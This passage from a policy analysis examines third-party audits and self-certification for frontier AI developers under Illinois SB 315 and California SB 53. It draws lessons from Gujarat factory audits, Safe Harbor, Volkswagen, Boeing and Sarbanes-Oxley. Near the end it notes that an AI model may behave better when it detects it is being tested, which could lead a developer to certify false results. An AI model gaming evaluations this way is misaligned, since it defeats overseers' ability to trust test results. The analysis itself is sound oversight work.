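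Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer shop for a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a price negotiated with the factory, and the fee was high enough to cover careful measurement. In what the researchers called back-checks, independent technicians repeated some of the readings at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks more closely.

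Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms getting the work.

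Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation among factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were also the factories the regulator was most likely to punish. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

This is strong evidence that auditors chosen and paid by their clients can mislead a regulator on a large scale, and that a different arrangement can make the same auditors more honest. It is less clear which of the three changes helped most, because factories in the new system got them all at once. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A second technician can measure the same chimney and show that the first reading was wrong, but much of a frontier AI audit involves judgment, so an auditor can be lenient without writing down a false number. But a signed report on OpenAI would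 have far more readers than a report on a dye factory, and some of them could notice if the audit was weak.

### Applying the three changes to frontier AI

SB 315 contains none of the three.

In Illinois, a developer hires its own auditor. The state could instead keep a list of qualified firms and assign one to each developer at random. California's verification organizations could form such a list once the state has designated some. Even with only two firms on the list, random assignment would stop the developer from picking the more lenient one. California's AB 1 would go further by having the state assign evaluators who work inside the company.

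**Central payment.** The ban on payment by results is a partial substitute for central payment, but the developer still pays the auditor. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the act, so the legislature could collect audit fees in the same way. Five developers paying $5 million each would create a pool of $25 million. A fixed fee would also stop auditors from competing on price, and that competition encourages them to cut corners.

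Illinois's SB 315 does not require anyone to repeat any part of the audit. The state receives a redacted report and has no stated power to examine the evidence behind it. A second team could check the audit by rerunning a sample of tests on a model the developer still has, which would show whether the reported results were plausible. To confirm that the developer ran the tests before release, the team would need the original logs. SB 315 does not require the developer to keep them, so these checks would also need a record-keeping rule.

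A state fund could also pay auditors a bonus for accuracy. SB 315 forbids the developer to base payment on the audit's results, but the fund could pay more to auditors whose findings held up in a second review, whether or not those findings favored the developer.

Honest reports changed behavior in Gujarat partly because a severe violation could bring a severe penalty. Such reports would have less effect under SB 315, whose penalties are small compared with what a developer can gain by skipping a costly safeguard.

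### Whether there are enough qualified auditors

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on *AB 1405* (2025) that AI auditing was immature and lacked the resources it would need. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, replied that people tend to move into new markets when there is work to do.

Auditing frontier developers alone would take few people. If ten people spent three months each year on each of five developers, the work would equal about 12 or 13 full-time jobs. As with state examiners, the difficulty is finding people who are both skilled and independent. Accounting firms know how to gather and document evidence, but few of their staff could judge a biological-weapons evaluation. Research groups such as METR can, but developers already invite them to test models before release. If such a group then audited the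 developer's safety work, it might have to assess its own tests. AB 1405 would forbid this in a covered audit, while SB 315 would only require the group to disclose the conflict.

A joint team could combine an accounting firm's methods with technical experts who had not worked on the models being audited. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins. Trials in 2027 would give auditors experience, but they would also show developers which auditors were easiest to please.

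### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

The example developer would earn the price of a $5 million audit in under 90 minutes, so cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. The objection is stronger for a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue, because the same audit would cost 1 percent of its revenue. Registration could also be expensive for small audit firms. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that running an earlier version of the registry would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered the full cost, each auditor would owe at least $250,000 a year if only 20 registered, or at least $25,000 if 200 did.

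On-site review and confidentiality agreements reduce the risk that auditors will leak a developer's secrets, but they could also stop an auditor from speaking up about an alarming finding. AB 1405 protects employees of audit firms who report their own firm's violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Technology trade groups had opposed this protection, arguing that it duplicated existing law. The whistleblower section of SB 315 covers only the developer's employees, so a junior auditor whose boss deleted a finding would have to rely on other laws.

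The most serious objection to outside audits is that they can give false assurance. Customers may read "substantially complied" as "safe", even if the framework was weak and the auditor saw only what the company chose to show. In Gujarat, a regulator who trusted the audits would have thought that 93 percent of factories met the particulate limit. An audit of that quality is worse than none, because it discourages people from looking further. Supporters can reply that an imperfect audit can still improve on a company's unverified word. That is true if the auditor has a reason to be honest, so the rules on who chooses and pays the auditor matter more than the audit requirement itself. It would also help if every report stated plainly that the auditor had not judged whether the framework was adequate.

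Critics also ask what standards auditors would use. SB 315 requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accountants but not for AI safety evaluators. The Business Software Alliance would rather rely on impact assessments, but companies usually write those themselves, and audits are meant to avoid that kind of self-assessment. In a 2024 report that the Judiciary Committee quotes, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that auditors disclose their methods while standards are still developing, so that others can evaluate the auditors' work. Some audit tasks also don't need an agreed standard. For example, auditors can check whether a company ran a test it promised, even if experts don't yet agree on how to design a good one.

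## How self-certification has worked in other industries

Companies in other industries have certified their own compliance for decades, so there is a record of what happens when they do it falsely. New York's cybersecurity certificates are part of that record. In the four larger cases below, American companies certified that they protected Europeans' personal data, Volkswagen certified that its diesel cars met pollution limits, Boeing employees certified parts of a new airliner, and executives of listed companies certified their accounts.

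### Transatlantic data transfers

Since the 1990s, European law has restricted the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy rules, including the United States. In 2000 the European Commission accepted a workaround called Safe Harbor. An American company could receive the data if it published a promise to follow seven privacy principles and declared every year to the US Department of Commerce that it was doing so. The department kept a public list of participating companies. If a company broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could pursue it for deceiving the public.

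This system is the most like SB 53 of the four. The company made a public promise and filed a statement, and no official examined its conduct beforehand.

The early reviews of Safe Harbor were discouraging. The European Commission's *The implementation of Commission Decision 520/2000/EC* (2004) reported that nobody had audited any of the 400 or so members, because audits were expensive and the Commission had no power to demand them. The Commission's contractors instead reviewed the privacy policies of a tenth of the members. A substantial minority had no public policy, so the FTC, which could enforce only published promises, could not act against them. One early study, quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities*, found an "abysmal level of implementation".

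The Australian consultancy Galexia then checked every entry on the government's list. *The US Safe Harbor* (2008) found 1,109 current members, of which only 348 met the most basic requirements. Galexia tested only one of the seven principles, on resolving disputes, so the number that complied with all seven was probably lower. Another 206 organizations falsely claimed on their websites to be members. Independent seal programs, which are supposed to vouch for a company's privacy practices, had accredited 36 of these.

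In *EU/US Safe Harbor*, Connolly (2013) told the European Parliament that false claims of Safe Harbor membership had risen to 331 in 2010 and 427 in 2013. Some came from household names with hundreds of millions of customers. Membership had roughly tripled since 2008, so the false share of claims may have fallen. Connolly put that share at one in seven, while *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (European Commission, 2013) put it at about 10 percent.

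Anyone could expose a false claim of membership by comparing a company's website with the public list. Yet by the time Connolly testified, the FTC had brought only six such cases, all against small companies. That is about 3 percent of the false claims Galexia had already investigated and found in 2008. As with a missing transparency report, a penalty depended mostly on whether the enforcer chose to act.

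The FTC had expected European regulators to send it complaints, but none arrived in the first ten years. This was more likely because people in Europe couldn't see what an American company did with their data than because companies were complying, as the 2004 review had suggested they might be.

Enforcement picked up after Connolly's testimony. In 2014 the FTC settled with 14 companies, including three American football teams, and it had brought 39 Safe Harbor cases by the time the program ended, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges*. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020, both times mainly because of American surveillance rather than companies' false claims. The FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement* lists 65 cases under the two programs through 2022.

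### What the FTC could do about a broken promise

Most of those cases ended in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts certain terms, usually without admitting fault. In a typical Privacy Shield order, the FTC explains, the company promises not to misrepresent its participation in such programs again, and it pays nothing. The FTC filed 101 internet privacy actions in a decade but lacked authority to impose fines for most violations, according to GAO's *Your Internet Privacy* (2019), a summary of work by Congress's auditors.

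In 2020, the commissioners disagreed over a settlement with a data-center company owned by NTT. The company had used its claimed membership of Privacy Shield as a selling point. Chopra voted against the settlement because it had "no money, no help for victims" and no admission of liability, despite evidence that businesses had relied on the claim (*Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, 2020). Simons, Phillips and Wilson replied that the order was stricter than the 14 earlier ones under Privacy Shield, because it required outside assessments for as long as the company took part in the program. They also thought a longer lawsuit would take staff away from other investigations (*Majority Statement of Chairman Joseph J. Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*, 2020).

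A company that breaks an order is in much more trouble. It can owe up to $50,120 per violation, or per day if the violation continues, according to a letter from the FTC (2023) to the European Commission. Three large companies have paid for breaking earlier orders:

| Company | Year | Penalty | Share of a recent year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2012 | $22.5 million | About 0.05 percent |
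| Facebook | 2019 | $5 billion | About 9 percent |
| Twitter | 2022 | $150 million | About 3 percent |

The Facebook penalty, which Simons (2019) called record-breaking, shows that violating a consent order can lead to a large fine. But a company that expects only an order for its first violation has little reason to comply until it gets one.

The FTC acknowledged that many of the cases concerned companies that had let their certification lapse or had never completed it. Far fewer concerned what a company did with people's data, and in those cases the problem had often already been exposed in some other way. CafePress, an online shop, had suffered a data breach and covered it up. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Flo, a fertility app, was sharing its users' health information with Facebook.

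In 2023 a third program, the Data Privacy Framework, replaced Privacy Shield. It had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The Commerce Department now makes spot checks, sends companies questionnaires and refers unresolved cases to enforcers, an official told an IAPP (2026) conference of privacy professionals. The department had begun checking more strictly years earlier, under European pressure. It asked 18 percent of first-time applicants to improve their paperwork in 2010 and 56 percent in 2013. When the European Commission published *Annexes to COM(2024)451* (2024), the FTC was investigating several companies but had not yet issued a decision under the new program.

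The FTC could also pursue a developer that broke its published framework, even if no state did. A first offense would probably lead to an order but no fine. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ruled out the faster route the agency usually took to make companies repay their customers. But if the developer in the earlier example was already under an FTC order when it sent 400 business customers a false safety summary, it could owe about $20 million, counting each summary as one violation. That is ten times the likely maximum under SB 53.

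Whether the FTC would act depends increasingly on the president. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of a commissioner without cause. PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board has since asked whether the ruling undermines the Data Privacy Framework. Duball, however, quotes an American official who sees no practical change in the FTC's role. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) reports that days after the ruling, the FTC claimed the law it enforces could override certain state AI laws. The agency admitted that the law has no express provision for this. The FTC, the federal agency best placed to enforce a developer's promises, may therefore try to block some state AI laws.

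### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that the model meets pollution limits. Carmakers run most of the tests themselves and submit the results to the EPA, which repeats only a fraction of the tests.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect a laboratory test from signs such as the movement of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Of the 11 million cars with this software worldwide, about 590,000 were in the United States.

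The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the problem while trying to show that diesel cars could be clean. It paid engineers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to test three diesel cars on the road. In 2013 the engineers drove the cars around California with equipment on board to measure the exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied.

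After the researchers' measurements showed that something was wrong, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. Regulators got the company to admit the real cause in September 2015 by refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation.

In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, including about $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate their owners. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The penalties came to nearly 2 percent of its 2016 revenue, and the two settlements together came to about 8 percent. Most of the money went to customers, who had paid extra for "clean diesel", but the pollution also harmed people who had never bought a Volkswagen.

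The bill was large in large part because the Clean Air Act counted each car with the illegal software as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $37,500 at the time. The maximum for the roughly 480,000 cars in the EPA's first notice was about $18 billion. SB 53 has no comparable unit for counting violations, because a developer may have one model and millions of users.

Two Volkswagen employees went to prison in the United States, an engineer for 40 months and a manager for seven years. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Volkswagen had to accept an independent monitor inside the company for three years. The EPA began testing cars in ways that carmakers could not predict, and from 2017 the EU required tests on real roads as well as in the laboratory.

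### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work on their own company's aircraft, and a little over 40 FAA staff oversaw them. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt potential undue pressure.

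The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Late in development, Boeing extended it to work at much lower speeds. According to the Justice Department, two Boeing pilots concealed this change from the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need. That group left MCAS out of its report, and airlines' manuals did not mention it. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive simulator training, which would have made the aircraft harder to sell.

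No outsider discovered the deception before two 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS. Investigators then obtained Boeing's internal messages, including one from 2016 in which its chief technical pilot for the model wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators.

Boeing settled a criminal fraud charge in January 2021 for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a day of Boeing's 2018 revenue. In January 2020, Boeing had estimated that the order grounding the 737 MAX would cost it over $18 billion, about 75 times the penalty.

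The settlement put off prosecution for three years, on condition that Boeing improve its compliance program. Two days before the three years were up, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and the Justice Department later concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department settled without a conviction for a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and a judge dismissed the charge that November. The government had other reasons to be lenient, since Boeing is one of two large airliner makers and a major military supplier.

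Prosecutors charged only one person, the chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The former chief executive paid $1 million to settle a claim that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 but still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who works on its behalf, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Supervisors who put undue pressure on these employees can face civil penalties. The act also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety violations, and limits what the FAA may delegate when a critical design feature is new. The FAA had separately stopped letting Boeing certify individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and returned part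 of that authority only in 2025.

### Executives' signatures on financial reports

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the internal controls that produce the figures. An outside auditor checks the annual accounts, and a federal board created by the act inspects the auditors.

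HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was the first big test. It had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion over several years. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, testified that he balked at signing the certification in August 2002, two weeks after the act became law, but that colleagues talked him into it. Seven months later he confessed to prosecutors. All five people who had served as finance chief pleaded guilty, and HealthSouth paid about $545 million to settle with the SEC and its investors, roughly a seventh of its yearly revenue. But in 2005 a jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who said his subordinates had deceived him.

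In this case, the personal signature frightened someone who knew the truth, but it did not help prosecutors prove what the man in charge knew. Prosecutors have rarely relied on the certification crime since.

Studies of certification's effects have reached mixed results. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered executives of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their companies' recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors hardly reacted, whether or not executives signed on time. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2006) found that share prices rose at companies whose executives did sign. Both studies measured investors' reactions, so neither shows whether the accounts became more honest.

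*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies increasingly inflated their reported profits through accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay, until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, and did so less afterward. But they more often changed the business itself to reach a target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, which an auditor cannot easily object to. Frontier developers could respond similarly, by making fewer false statements but vaguer promises.

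The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made many changes, so it is hard to credit executives' signatures with any improvement in financial reporting. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that reporting seemed to have improved, but that the research could not establish how much of the improvement was due to the act.

If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the SEC make the chief executive and finance chief return their bonuses and any profits from selling company shares in the year after the faulty accounts were issued. The SEC does not have to prove that either executive knew about the misconduct. In 2011 the former head of CSK Auto, a chain of car-parts shops, returned $2.8 million although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. A similar AI rule could require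 executives to return a launch bonus if their company had skipped a test it promised to run.

### Comparing the four

| | Could an outsider test the claim? | Who was personally exposed? | Did penalties come before or after harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfers | Membership yes, treatment of data mostly no | Almost nobody | The FTC could act before harm, but usually without a fine |
| Volkswagen | Yes, with equipment on the road | Engineers and managers; the chief executive stayed out of reach | After years of excess pollution |
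| Boeing | No | One pilot, acquitted; the chief executive paid $1 million | After 346 deaths |
| Financial reports | Only in part | The chief executive and finance chief, by name | Possible before harm, but usually after investors had lost money |

Of the substantive claims, Volkswagen's was the easiest to test, and a small university team exposed it as false for a tiny fraction of what the company later paid. False Safe Harbor claims were even easier to expose, but hundreds of them still went unpunished. When outsiders could not test a claim, insiders revealed the truth, as at HealthSouth, or a disaster did, as at Boeing.

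A released AI model is partly like a diesel car, because outsiders can try it and find that it gives dangerous help the developer said it would refuse. But trying the model would not show them whether the developer had skipped a test.

Senior executives mostly escaped punishment, even when their companies paid billions. Only Sarbanes-Oxley specified in advance which individuals were responsible, and even then a chief executive could claim not to have known about the wrongdoing. SB 53 doesn't specify any responsible individuals. Like the FTC's approach and Sarbanes-Oxley, it does let the state act before anyone is hurt, though the Volkswagen and Boeing cases suggest that it is harder to get an enforcer to act then than after the harm is done.

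### Where frontier AI differs

Safe Harbor had thousands of members, so officials could miss most false claims. An enforcer overseeing only a handful of frontier developers could not give that reason for missing them. But companies in a small industry are also harder to punish severely. The government was lenient with Boeing partly because it could not easily do without the company, and it already buys AI from several frontier developers.

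Volkswagen's cars had to meet a numerical emissions limit, and listed companies follow detailed accounting rules, but frontier developers have no agreed test for whether a model is safe enough. A researcher who gets a worse result than the developer therefore hasn't necessarily shown that the developer lied.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that made its cars perform better when they detected a test, and prosecutors could show that the engineers did this in order to cheat. An AI model can also behave better when it detects a test, even if nobody programmed it to. Its developer might then sincerely certify a false result. SB 53's good-faith exemption for a developer's statements would probably apply in that case, if the developer's belief was also reasonable.

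Volkswagen and Boeing could both pay for the harm they caused and stay in business, but a developer whose model causes a catastrophe may not be able to. The harm in those cases also led to some useful reforms, although Congress took 21 months after the second crash to pass its act. If the first AI failure is a catastrophe, lessons learned afterward will come too late for its victims, and there may be far more of them than in the Volkswagen and Boeing cases.

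### Where the comparison fails

Volkswagen and Boeing each needed a certificate from an agency before they could sell, and the agency relied on the company's own tests or staff to grant it. SB 53 requires no such certificate, so the companies' deceptions happened under a stricter system than California's. That is a bad sign for self-certification. It also means that the remedies that worked, such as refusing to approve Volkswagen's next models, have no equivalent in SB 53.

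The Volkswagen, Boeing and HealthSouth cases are famous because they went wrong. American carmakers have certified their own compliance with federal crash-safety standards since the late 1960s, and they don't need approval before selling a car. The federal highway safety agency buys some of the cars, tests them and can order a recall. That system has attracted less attention, perhaps because it works better or because fewer people have examined it.

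Scandals show how false certificates come to light but not how common they are. Measuring that requires checking companies that nobody suspects, as researchers did with the factories in Gujarat. Of the four cases here, only the data-transfer program was checked this way. Galexia checked every member on the program's list, and fewer than a third passed.
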